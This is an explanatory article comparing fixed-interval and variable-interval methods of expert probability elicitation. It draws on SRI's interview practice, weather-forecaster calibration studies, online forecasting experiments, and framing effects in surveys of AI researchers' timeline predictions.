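# Fixed-interval and variable-interval methods for eliciting probability distributions from experts

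## The two question formats and how an interviewer uses them

Expert elicitation is the practice of turning an expert's judgement about an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. Analysts use it when suitable data do not exist, such as for the sales of a product that has not yet been launched or the reliability of a component in a one-off engineering project. A best guess alone does not show how sure the expert is. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of two experts who both estimate a proportion at 50%. The first thinks there is an even chance that the true value lies between 45% and 60%, while the second gives the same chance to a range of 30% to 75%.

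An analyst can elicit a whole distribution from an expert in two ways. In the fixed-interval method, the analyst names values and the expert gives their probabilities. In the variable-interval method, the analyst names probabilities and the expert gives the matching values. Much of the practical advice on both methods comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose members interviewed managers and engineers professionally in the 1970s and had the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as consultants.

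### Points on a cumulative distribution

Both methods produce points on the same curve. The cumulative distribution F gives, for each value x, the probability that the quantity X turns out at or below x:

F(x) = P(X ≤ x)

The curve starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, draw one for the demand for a machine, on which the probability that demand will not exceed 35,000 machines is 0.65. The same point can also be read in reverse, from probability to value. The p quantile of a quantity (older papers say "fractile") is the value it has probability p of not exceeding, so 35,000 machines is the 65% quantile of demand. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 25% and 75% quantiles are the lower and upper quartiles.

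In a fixed-interval question, the interviewer gives the expert a value x and asks for F(x). In a variable-interval question, the interviewer gives a probability p and asks for the x at which F(x) = p. If F rises smoothly, the two questions are inverses, and an expert with settled beliefs would give the same curve in either format.

The equivalence is not quite exact when the quantity moves in steps. Staël von Holstein and Matheson give the example of an interest rate that changes by quarter points. The expert may think that a rate below 5½% is less likely than not, but that a rate of 5½% or below is more likely than not. No value then has a cumulative probability of exactly 50%.

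The curve also gives the probability of any range, by subtraction: P(a < X ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a). The curve is steep where the expert has assigned a lot of probability to a narrow range of values. If it is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, the expert is confident and perhaps overconfident.

### P-methods, V-methods and PV-methods

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) sets out the classification that SRI used, which sorts techniques by the scale on which the expert answers. In a P-method, the value is fixed and the expert gives a probability. In a V-method, the probability is fixed and the expert gives a value. In a PV-method, the expert gives both, for instance by drawing the curve.

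The methods also differ in how the expert answers. The expert can answer directly by stating a number, or indirectly by choosing between two bets, which the interviewer adjusts until the expert has no preference between them. One of the bets may depend on a random device such as a spinning wheel, or both may depend on the quantity itself. In their manual, Staël von Holstein and Matheson classify the methods along both dimensions as follows.

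| | Bet against an outside chance | Compare two events about the quantity | State a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-method (value fixed) | Probability wheel | Relative likelihoods (odds) | Cumulative probability |
| V-method (probability fixed) | Probability wheel; events of known chance | Interval technique | Quantile |
| PV-method (neither fixed) | | | Drawing a graph; verbal descriptions such as "high" or "low", which the expert then quantifies |

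They considered most of the bottom row of little use, because they found that people can seldom express their uncertainty as a complete curve. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a critical review, still uses the three-way split, dividing questions into those that fix the probability, those that fix the value and those that fix neither.

The names are easy to confuse. The letter in "P-method" and "V-method" stands for what the expert supplies. In a P-method, or fixed-interval method, the interviewer fixes values and the expert gives probabilities. Abbas and colleagues later called this "fixed variable values". In a V-method, or variable-interval method, the interviewer fixes probabilities and the expert gives values, which they called "fixed probability". "Fixed variable" and "variable interval" therefore refer to opposite methods. *Prior knowledge elicitation*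 (2021), a long review of the field, matches the older names correctly but reports that the variable-interval method did slightly better in a 2008 experiment by Abbas and colleagues, when the fixed-value method did.

### Cumulative questions and bins

Fixed-interval questions come in two kinds. In the cumulative kind, the analyst asks how likely it is that a quantity will be at most a given value, such as sales of at most 2,000 units, and repeats the question for other values. Each answer gives one point on the cumulative distribution curve. In the other kind, the analyst divides the range into separate bins and asks for the probability of each, and the answers must sum to 100%. For example, an expert might give 25% to sales of up to 1,000 units, 15% to sales between 1,000 and 2,000, 40% to sales between 2,000 and 3,000, and 20% to anything higher. Adding these in order gives cumulative probabilities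 of 25%, 40%, 80% and 100%.

Cumulative questions overlap, so an expert's answers can contradict each other. In a sample interview that Staël von Holstein and Matheson reconstructed from a real one with the details disguised, a marketing manager puts the chance of sales below 3,000 units at 90% and later, on the wheel, puts the chance of sales below 2,500 at 95%. These answers are inconsistent because a cumulative probability can't fall as the sales figure rises. Bins rule out this error, since adding another bin can never lower the running total, but the expert has to divide 100% among all the bins at once.

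In a popular version, called the roulette method, the expert places chips in the bins. Dstl suggests ten bins of equal width and between ten and twenty chips. With twenty chips, each is worth 5%, so an outcome with a 1% chance gets either far too much probability or none. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a mapping study of elicitation for clinical trials, notes that experts find the chips intuitive, but that answers to quantile questions depend less on the facilitator's choice of range and on the number and placement of the bins.

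Some procedures mix the formats. In what Dstl calls the probability method, the expert first gives a range and a median, say 100 to 300 units with a median of 160. The facilitator uses those answers to work out two cut-off points, here 140 and about 210, and asks for the probability below the first and above the second. In Dstl's example, the expert answers 20% and 10%. Because half of the probability lies on each side of the median, 30% lies between 140 and 160, and 40% between 160 and 210.

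### The probability wheel

SRI's favourite instrument was the probability wheel, a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer can change the relative size of the sectors, and so the chance that the disk will stop with the pointer in the orange. The expert then chooses between two bets with the same prize, one on orange and one on an event involving the uncertain quantity.

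In the fixed-interval version, the interviewer fixes the event "sales of at most 2,000 units" and varies the orange share of the wheel. When half of the disk is orange, the expert prefers to bet on the wheel, so the expert's probability for the event must be below 50%. At 30% orange, the expert prefers to bet on the event, so the probability must be above 30%. At 40%, the expert is indifferent, so the interviewer records F(2,000) = 0.40.

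In the variable-interval version, the interviewer keeps the wheel at 40% orange and changes the event. The expert prefers the wheel to a bet on sales of at most 1,500 units, so F(1,500) is below 0.40, but prefers a bet on sales of at most 2,500 units to the wheel, so F(2,500) is above 0.40. At 2,000 units the expert is indifferent, so the interviewer records 2,000 as the 40% quantile, the same point on the curve as in the fixed-interval version.

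Staël von Holstein and Matheson nevertheless considered the wheel less effective when the probability is fixed. They argued that the expert then has to evaluate a sequence of events until one matches the wheel, rather than evaluate the uncertainty of a single event, as when the value is fixed.

The two formats can require the same number of choices, three each in the example above, but differ in how much thought each choice takes. An expert who has formed a view of "at most 2,000" can compare it with sectors of different sizes, which the expert can see. An expert who is asked about 1,500, then 2,500, then 2,000 must form three views. For ten points of a curve, at three choices a point, the expert must think about ten events if the value stays fixed at each point and thirty if it changes with each choice.

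The argument is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' judgement. They give it as the reason for their preference and report no trial in which people used the wheel both ways. It also may not apply to direct questions, where the expert states a number and the interviewer can't see any search that led to it.

They also liked the wheel because it shows the chance that an event will happen together with the chance that it will not, so the expert cannot raise one without seeing the other shrink. They recommended it only for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because people cannot tell very small sectors apart. For rarer events, an interviewer can use an event of known probability, such as ten heads in a row (about 1 in 1,000), and look for a value that seems just as unlikely. This is a V-method, and it works only if somebody knows the odds. The manual puts a royal flush at roughly 1 in 65,000,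 but the chance of being dealt one in five cards from a full deck is 1 in 649,740.

### The interval technique

In the best-known V-method, which needs no wheel, the interviewer splits the range of outcomes at some value and asks which side the expert would rather bet on. The interviewer then moves the dividing point to shrink the favoured side until the expert is indifferent. At that point the expert considers the two sides equally likely, so the dividing point is the median. The interviewer splits the lower half in the same way to find the lower quartile, and the upper half to find the upper quartile. In the manual's illustration, the median is 230 and the quartiles are 200 and 270. If these answers reflect the expert's beliefs, the expert should be indifferent between betting that the outcome falls between 200 and 270 and betting that it falls outside that range, which the interviewer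 can check.

Dstl teaches a version of the bisection method in which the facilitator asks for the "most likely" value and treats it as the median, to avoid confusing the expert. The two values are the same in a symmetrical distribution. But if the expert's uncertainty is lopsided, as it often is for costs and completion dates, the most likely value can be far from the median, and the facilitator then asks for the quartiles from the wrong starting point. Quartiles are also not easy to explain. Dstl tried the method in 2011 on four analysts, who had to estimate the road distance between two football stadiums and struggled at first to understand the quartile questions.

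Errors compound because each split depends on the one before. Suppose an expert's attempts at even splits consistently put 45% of the probability on the lower side. The supposed median is then the 45% quantile, and the supposed lower quartile has 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of the probability below it instead of 25%. After ten splits, the bottom interval should have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 but has only about a third of that. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advised stopping at the quartiles.

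Their other complaint was that the technique gives distributions that are too narrow, because people find the quartiles by moving away from the median and do not move far enough. The marketing manager in the sample interview is an example. Asked interval questions, the manager gives a median of 1,200 units and quartiles of 1,000 and 1,400, which leaves a 25% chance of sales below 1,000. The interviewer had earlier plotted that chance as 45%, based on the manager's answers with the wheel. (The plot contains a slip, since the manager was indifferent between a 45% chance on the wheel and a bet on sales *above* 1,000, which implies a 55% chance of sales below. Both figures are far above 25%.) The interviewer attributes the discrepancy to the interval questions, uses the wheel again to check several points, and fits the final curve mainly to those later answers. That choice assumes that the wheel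 is more accurate, which the interview cannot confirm because it does not report how many units the product sold.

### Anchoring and the order of the interview

Anchoring is the failure to move far enough from a starting value, and SRI built much of its interview around it. Kahneman and Tversky explained the effect in a report for SRI that Staël von Holstein and Matheson reprinted as an appendix to the manual. When people give a low value that they think the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding, the truth should fall outside that range in 20% of cases. In the research that Kahneman and Tversky summarised, it did so in about 50%, which means such ranges are far too narrow by the usual test of calibration. They attributed this to anchoring on a best guess, which people form even when nobody asks for one, and to unstated assumptions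 that conditions will stay normal.

Another experiment in the same report suggests that fixed-interval questions can cause anchoring too. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group for the probability that Turkey had more than 5 million people, and another group for the probability that it had more than 65 million. Both groups then estimated the population. The median estimate was 25 million in the first group and 35 million in the second, although the researchers had told them that the figure in the question was arbitrary. The opening question was a fixed-interval question, and the value it fixed was the anchor. An expert can therefore anchor on values the interviewer names, or on their own median if the interviewer asks for it first.

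SRI's remedy lay in the conduct of the whole interview, which had five stages.

In the first stage, motivating, the interviewer explains the task and brings out any reason the expert may have to shade the answers. For example, if a marketing manager boasts of having beaten every sales forecast by 400% for four years, the interviewer can expect low figures. In the next stage, structuring, the interviewer defines the quantity precisely enough that a clairvoyant could name its value without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" is too vague, so the interviewer might ask instead about the closing price of 10,000 bushels of durum wheat at the Chicago exchange on a given day. The expert also chooses the units, since an unfamiliar scale can act as an anchor.

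The interviewer counters anchoring mainly in the third stage, conditioning. The interviewer proposes an extremely high or low value, then asks the expert to imagine learning some years later that it had come true and to explain how. People can explain an outcome fairly easily once they suppose it has happened, and explaining it brings to mind possibilities they had overlooked while focusing on a best guess. If the expert seems to be working from a business plan or last year's figure, the interviewer can ask for other relevant numbers to offset its influence.

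Encoding begins only then. The interviewer should not start by asking for a likely value, or choose a first value that might look significant. The first setting of the wheel should be much too small and the second much too large, so that the expert gets two easy choices before the hard ones. The interviewer uses the wheel for five to ten values, moves between them without any pattern, and plots the answers out of the expert's sight so that the expert does not try to keep to a smooth line. The SRI interview uses the interval technique, a variable-interval method, only at the end, as a check after the fixed-interval answers.

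In the final stage, verifying, the interviewer draws a curve through the points and tests what it implies. In one of the manual's examples, about the number of tanks in use in five years, the curve gives a probability of 0.27 to the range from 400 to 600, 0.17 to the range from 600 to 1,000, and 0.31 to the range from 1,000 to 1,200. The middle range is the least likely of the three, although it is twice as wide as the others. This may be a mistake, or the expert may have two scenarios in mind, a tank that works only in the desert and one that also works in the tropics, so the interviewer has to ask which. The interviewer also reads points off the curve and turns them back into bets. If the curve shows a 65% chance of sales below 1,400 units, the expert should be indifferent between betting on that event and betting on orange on a wheel that is 65% orange.

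A typical interview took between 30 and 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the stages before encoding took longer than the encoding itself. Staël von Holstein and Matheson thought that written questionnaires, completed without an interviewer, usually lead to serious biases, and accepted them only as a first approximation from people with experience of the task. Surveys of AI researchers later used both formats in written questionnaires. Staël von Holstein and Matheson were also wary of asking for just the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Three such values are likely to look consistent with one another, and they don't show whether the underlying distribution is too narrow.

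## Experiments comparing the two formats

SRI based its preference for fixed-interval questions on its interviewers' experience. Researchers have since compared the two formats in experiments, but they have not all used the same measure. A format can do well on one measure, such as coherence, calibration or closeness to the truth, and badly on the others.

An expert's answers are coherent if they don't contradict each other. A 25% quantile above the median is incoherent, and so are bin probabilities that add up to 110%. An analyst can spot either mistake before anyone knows the outcome. Checking calibration takes many outcomes, because the analyst has to count how often the expert's 50% ranges contain the true value. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather can give the middle half of past temperatures for the month as a 50%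 range. Over the years that range will contain the temperature about half the time, but it will be much wider than a forecaster's.

### Two ways of using the wheel

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the fixed-interval and variable-interval versions of the probability wheel. It was the most direct test of SRI's preference and appeared thirty years after SRI's manual.

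Abbas and colleagues found a "slight but consistent" advantage for the fixed-interval version on several measures. Its answers were more often monotonic, meaning that the cumulative probability rose with the value as it should, and its quantile estimates were more accurate and precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

These results agree with SRI's view but only weakly support its reasoning that the variable-interval version makes an expert think about more events. If thinking about new events took up most of an interview, the variable-interval version should have been much slower, but it was only slightly slower.

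The result may not fully carry over to questionnaires with typed answers. Typing an answer involves no series of choices, so an advantage that comes from making those choices easier could disappear. The advantage in coherence could also shrink, since a person typing five quantiles can see them all at once and put them in order. However, in a later experiment with typed answers, described below, some people did not put them in order.

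### Weather forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee

Weather forecasters are good subjects for calibration tests because they learn the outcome within a day or two. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, worked with four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver, who averaged 26 years of experience. From August 1972 to March 1973, the four made 254 forecasts of high and low temperatures during their ordinary shifts.

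Two of the forecasters used a variable-interval method. For each temperature, they used the interval technique to find the median, the quartiles, and then the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which gave a 50% range and a 75% range. The other two also began with a median, but then stated the probability that the temperature would fall within ranges 5°F and 9°F wide centred on that median.

Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, repeated the experiment in Milwaukee with five forecasters, three of whom used the variable-interval method. The forecasters made 699 forecasts, some for 36 hours ahead.

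| Office | Method | Range | Average stated probability | Share of temperatures inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Variable-interval | 6.2°F wide on average | 50% | 45.5% |
| Denver | Variable-interval | 11.7°F wide on average | 75% | 73.5% |
| Denver | Fixed-interval | 5°F wide | 60% | 46% |
| Denver | Fixed-interval | 9°F wide | 80% | 66% |
| Milwaukee | Variable-interval | 5.9°F wide on average | 50% | 53.9% |
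| Milwaukee | Variable-interval | 10.1°F wide on average | 75% | 79.4% |
| Milwaukee | Fixed-interval | 5°F wide | 47% | 40% |
| Milwaukee | Fixed-interval | 9°F wide | 72% | 66% |

The variable-interval forecasters were well calibrated in both cities, while the fixed-interval forecasters were overconfident by 14 percentage points in Denver and by 6 or 7 in Milwaukee. SRI's interviewers would have expected the opposite, since they considered the interval technique, a variable-interval method, prone to overconfidence and advised stopping at the quartiles. The variable-interval forecasters in Denver went one split further, and their 75% ranges were better calibrated than their 50% ranges.

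The experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the method from differences between forecasters, because each forecaster used only one method. In Denver, one variable-interval forecaster's 50% ranges contained 37.5% of temperatures and the other's contained 52.9%. That difference is about as large as the difference between the methods. With nine forecasters in all, a few overconfident people in the fixed-interval groups could have produced the whole difference between the methods.

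Biased medians alone cannot explain why both fixed-interval forecasters in Denver were overconfident. One forecaster's medians were 1.5°F too low on average, and a range centred in the wrong place will miss more often. But the other's medians were off by only 0.1°F on average, and that forecaster still gave the 5°F ranges an average probability of 62% when they contained 47% of the temperatures.

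The Denver results also show that better-calibrated forecasts are not always closer to the truth. The fixed-interval forecasters were worse calibrated, but their medians missed the actual temperature by an average of 3.6°F, compared with 4.1°F and 3.9°F for the variable-interval forecasters, who worked on days when the temperature was further from its usual level. Murphy and Winkler also built 50% ranges from the previous five years' temperatures. These ranges contained 44.7% of outcomes, almost the same share as the forecasters' own, but they were 14.8°F wide, more than twice the width of the forecasters' ranges.

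Good averages can hide errors that cancel out. The Denver forecasters' 50% and 75% ranges contained 51.5% and 80.3% of temperatures 12 hours ahead, but only 39.4% and 66.7% of temperatures 24 hours ahead, because the forecasters had hardly widened their ranges for the longer lead time.

Even so, these forecasters did far better than the people in the research Kahneman and Tversky summarised for SRI, where 80% ranges missed the truth about half the time. Murphy and Winkler suggest it helped that the forecasters were experienced and were doing their usual job. The forecasters had been giving the public probabilities of rain for years. An expert on a one-off project, or on a technology that does not yet exist, has no such practice.

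### Producing a range and judging one

Laboratory studies with ordinary participants have tended to find better calibration with the fixed-interval method. In 1978, David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards found that people who gave probabilities for stated values were less overconfident than people who gave quantiles. In 1999, Peter Juslin and colleagues similarly reported that people were more overconfident when they had to produce a range than when they judged the probability of a range the researchers gave them.

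In 2007, Juslin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the small number of cases a person can recall. Suppose someone estimating a city's population recalls five cities that are a random sample of all similar cities. If asked how likely the population is to lie between 1 million and 2 million, the person can answer with the share of the five that fall in that range, which will be right on average.

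If the person has to give a range that almost certainly contains the answer, the natural choice is from the smallest of the five cities to the largest. This range is too narrow, because another city drawn at random has a one-in-three chance of falling outside it. The five cities create six gaps (one below the smallest, four between neighbours and one above the largest), and the new city is equally likely to fall in any of them. The person has recalled the cases fairly and counted them correctly, but has treated the spread of a small sample as the spread of the whole group.

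Being right on average does not guarantee calibration in the fixed-interval format either. Sometimes all five cities a person recalls will have populations between 1 million and 2 million, and a person who then answers 100% will sometimes be wrong.

The sampling explanation may also account for the weather forecasters' results. Under that explanation, fixed intervals give better results only if the questioner chooses the values without regard to what the expert has in mind. In Denver and Milwaukee, the fixed ranges were centred on the forecaster's median. If a forecaster recalls five cases, a range centred on their median always contains at least one of them, so the forecaster will give it a probability of at least 20%, even if it is so narrow that the outcome will rarely fall inside. If this is right, the forecasters were overconfident because of where the ranges were placed, and fixed values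 chosen in advance would have done better. The mixed procedure that Dstl teaches could have the same weakness, because the facilitator works out the cut-off points from the expert's range and median.

Another problem with variable-interval questions is that people may pay little attention to the probability in the question. The petroleum engineer E. C. Capen reported in 1976 that engineers gave much the same range whatever coverage the question asked for. A range that does not change with the requested coverage can be well calibrated for one level at most. Murphy and Winkler's forecasters did distinguish between levels. Their 75% range was 1.7 times as wide as their 50% range in Milwaukee and 1.9 times as wide in Denver, compared with 1.7 times in a normal distribution. But the forecasters built the wider range outwards from the narrower one, so they could hardly have given the same range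 for both. A questionnaire that asks directly for a 90% range does not prevent people from giving the same range they would give for another level.

An analyst could try to correct narrow ranges afterwards. A blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), proposes a simple rule. Suppose a person's 50% ranges contain the truth 33% of the time. In a normal distribution, the middle 33% extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the mean and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so the range needs to be about 1.5 times as wide. Tripling the new range gives a 95% range. For quantities that must be positive, the post recommends widening on a logarithmic scale, so a range from 80 to 125 around a guess of 100 would become roughly 72 to 140.

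The rule depends on the assumed 33% being accurate. If the Denver forecasters' errors followed a normal distribution, widening their 50% ranges by half would have raised coverage from 45.5% to about 64%, further from 50% than before. An analyst needs a record of the expert's past ranges to know how much to widen the next one, and experts on rare or distant events seldom have such a record.

### Typed answers

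Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested both formats in online surveys, which usually have no interviewer or wheel. They recruited 1,147 people online to complete five surveys of forecasting questions. One question asked for the value of the US dollar in Russian rubles at the end of May 2024. In the fixed-interval format, participants divided 100% among five bins: below 80 rubles, three bins of five rubles each, and 95 or above. In the variable-interval format, they typed the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

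The coherence result matches that of Abbas and colleagues, so the coherence problem with variable-interval questions is not limited to the wheel. Some participants typed quantiles that did not rise from one to the next. Some gave them in reverse order, and others gave numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because they thought they were being asked how likely each outcome was. The study's preprint, also titled *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, reports that errors and signs of confusion were more common in the quantile format.

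The main aim, however, was to find out which format is better at identifying good forecasters, and the quantile format did this clearly better. Participants' accuracy scores in the first and last surveys had a correlation of 0.58 when they gave quantiles and 0.26 when they gave probabilities for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in those scores for quantiles, but only 17% for bins. Zhu and colleagues also measured how consistently the questions within a set of six ranked the participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 for quantiles and from 0.06 to 0.56 for bins.

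This is partly because of the scoring. Zhu and colleagues used a different scoring rule for each format and tested both with simulated forecasters. When the outcome was unsurprising, skilled and unskilled forecasters got similar scores for their bins. When the outcome was very surprising, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities in the right place could get a perfect score. Bins also discard detail. If one person expects a rate of 91 rubles and another expects 94, both may put 80% on the bin from 90 to 95 and earn the same credit for it, even though their medians would differ.

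Murphy and Winkler had run into a related difficulty in Denver. They scored the fixed-interval forecasts with the Brier score, a penalty for which lower is better. If a forecaster gives a range probability r, the penalty is 2(1 − r)² when the temperature falls inside and 2r² when it falls outside. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected penalty is

r × 2(1 − r)² + (1 − r) × 2r² = 2r(1 − r)

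The penalty is largest at r = 0.5 and shrinks as r moves towards 0 or 1. The forecasters gave their 5°F ranges an average probability of 0.60, for which the formula gives a penalty of 0.48. Ranges of the same width based on past temperatures had an average probability of only 0.23, for which it gives 0.35. The actual penalties were 0.46 and 0.30, so the forecasts based on past temperatures appeared to be better than the forecasters' own. Murphy and Winkler point out that much of this advantage came from the score itself. A forecaster can easily be nearly certain that tomorrow's temperature will fall outside a narrow range around the monthly median, but such a forecast is of little use.

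The higher correlations for quantiles therefore mean that researchers can distinguish good forecasters from bad ones with fewer questions if they ask for quantiles. They do not mean that quantile answers are closer to the truth. This advantage is more useful for recruiting a forecasting team than for finding out what an existing panel of experts believes.

### How bins steer the answers

The main objection to fixed-interval questions is that the choice of bins affects the answers. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people tend to give every bin a similar probability. With four bins, someone who has no idea which is right may give each 25%, and someone with a definite view may start from 25% and adjust too little.

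The choice of bins can have a large effect on the answers. Suppose an expert believes there is a 40% chance that a product will sell at most 2,000 units, but gives each bin a probability halfway between their belief and an equal split across the bins. If two of four bins cover sales up to 2,000 units, the chance of selling at most 2,000 comes out at 45%. If only one of the four covers that range, and the range from 2,000 to 3,000 is divided in two instead, it comes out at 32.5%.

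| First analyst's bins | Belief | Answer | Second analyst's bins | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 25% | 25% | Up to 2,000 | 40% | 32.5% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 15% | 20% | 2,000 to 2,500 | 20% | 22.5% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 40% | 32.5% | 2,500 to 3,000 | 20% | 22.5% |
| Over 3,000 | 20% | 22.5% | Over 3,000 | 20% | 22.5% |

The first analyst concludes that the chance of selling at most 2,000 units is 45%, and the second concludes that it is 32.5%. Each set of answers adds up to 100%, so checking either set on its own for coherence would reveal no error.

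Bins can also hint at the answer. In the ruble question, the three middle bins ran from 80 to 95, which suggested to anyone who had never looked up the exchange rate that it was around that range. Asking for quantiles doesn't give this hint. The hint makes bins a poor test of what a person knew beforehand, although it may bring an uninformed person's answer closer to the truth.

Defenders of fixed intervals can reply that the analyst has some control over the effect. The analyst can detect it by giving each half of the panel a different set of bins, because both halves should give about the same probability of selling at most 2,000 units. The analyst can also replace the bins with separate cumulative questions. Each question has only two possible outcomes, above or below the value, so the drift is towards 50% however many other values the analyst asks about. In the example, the expert's 40%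 would become 45% in every version of the questionnaire. The answer would still be wrong, and the value in the question could still act as an anchor, as it did when Kahneman and Tversky asked about the population of Turkey. But the error would no longer depend on how the analyst had divided the rest of the range.

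## Fixed years and fixed probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will reach some level of ability use both formats, under other names. The fixed-years framing is a fixed-interval method in which the questionnaire gives dates and the researcher states how likely the milestone is by each one. The fixed-probabilities framing is a variable-interval method in which the questionnaire gives probabilities and the researcher states a number of years for each one. Researchers usually predict that the milestone will come later under the fixed-years framing, sometimes twice as far in the future.

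### How the survey asks about dates

The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a fourth round in 2024 and lists its results as "coming soon".

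In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of the participants to each framing. Each participant kept the same framing for every question about dates, to limit confusion. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the halves is probably due to how the questions were framed. But no participant answered in both formats, so the survey can't show how much any one person's answers would conflict.

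The central question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' questionnaire *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) words this question in two ways. The fixed-probabilities version is "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", repeated for 50% and 90%. The fixed-years version is "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", repeated for 20 and 40 years. Both versions tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

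Other questions cover narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In these, the fixed-probabilities version gives the probabilities in words as well as numbers ("small chance", "even chance", "high chance"), and the fixed-years version uses 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues explain that the 40 in the HLMI question entered an earlier survey by mistake and that they kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 round, lists the fixed years in its supplement as 10, 25 and 50, which is almost certainly wrong. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 survey, report in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that the 2016 survey used 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for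 the narrower milestones. The 2022 questionnaire has the same figures.

### The gap from 2016 to 2024

In 2016, Grace and colleagues saw framing effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. For HLMI, they regressed the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date on framing, region, seniority, gender and citations. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34 (p = 0.044).

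To convert the −0.34 coefficient to a percentage, we need to know how they coded the framing, and the paper says only that they "standardized inputs". If they coded it as 0 or 1, forecasts under fixed probabilities were 29% shorter, since e^−0.34 is 0.71. If they divided it by its standard deviation, about 0.5 for an even split, the full effect would be twice as large on the log scale, and forecasts would be 49% shorter.

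The regional results support the smaller figure, 29%. The coefficient for North America compared with Asia was 1.05, which implies that North American forecasts are 2.9 times as long on the plain coding, or about 11 times as long if the coefficient is divided by the standard deviation. The paper's separate forecasts for the two regions, 74 and 30 years, differ by a factor of 2.5, which is much closer to 2.9. The 29% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 49%.

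In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues' main question defined human-level machine intelligence more loosely, as machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed years were 10, 20 and 50. They write that the 289 respondents gave timelines 57% shorter under fixed probabilities than under fixed years, but they appear to have misread the regression. The coefficient is −0.570 on the log scale, and e^−0.57 is 0.57, so the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 61% shorter.

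Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons they made. The 2019 result could therefore be due to chance, but this is less likely given that the 2016 and 2023 surveys found a gap in the same direction.

The framing may affect whether researchers seem to have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who had answered the HLMI question in the same framing in 2016. Between the two surveys, the fixed-years answers changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities answers showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). This is weak evidence because the sample is so small.

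Grace and colleagues report that fixed years again produced later predictions in 2022. When the two framings were combined, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 37 years. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 years away under fixed years. One of the 2023 survey's main findings was that the combined forecast had dropped by 13 years since 2022, which is less than the 17-year gap between the framings. That drop is still informative, because both rounds used both framings.

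People who cite the survey rarely give both figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects as a weakness of expert surveys but gives the 2023 result as a single year, 2047. The survey's forecasts are also out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had expected less progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

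A survey on a different subject found no clear gap between the two methods. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel from its own point of view. When given fixed dates, the researchers gave median probabilities of 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. When given fixed probabilities, they gave median years of 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

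The chance for 2100 was 70% with fixed years and 90% with fixed probabilities. For 2034, it was 25% with fixed years and 18% with fixed probabilities, using straight-line interpolation between 2030 and 2050. The fixed-year curve was therefore flatter, starting higher and ending lower. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the framings in the dates for a 50% chance (p = 0.88). So the two framings do not always produce a gap in the middle of the distribution, even among AI researchers.

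### The raw answers in 2023

Grace and colleagues got the figures of 17 and 34 years by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the answers before any fitting. The answers for HLMI were as follows.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
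| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
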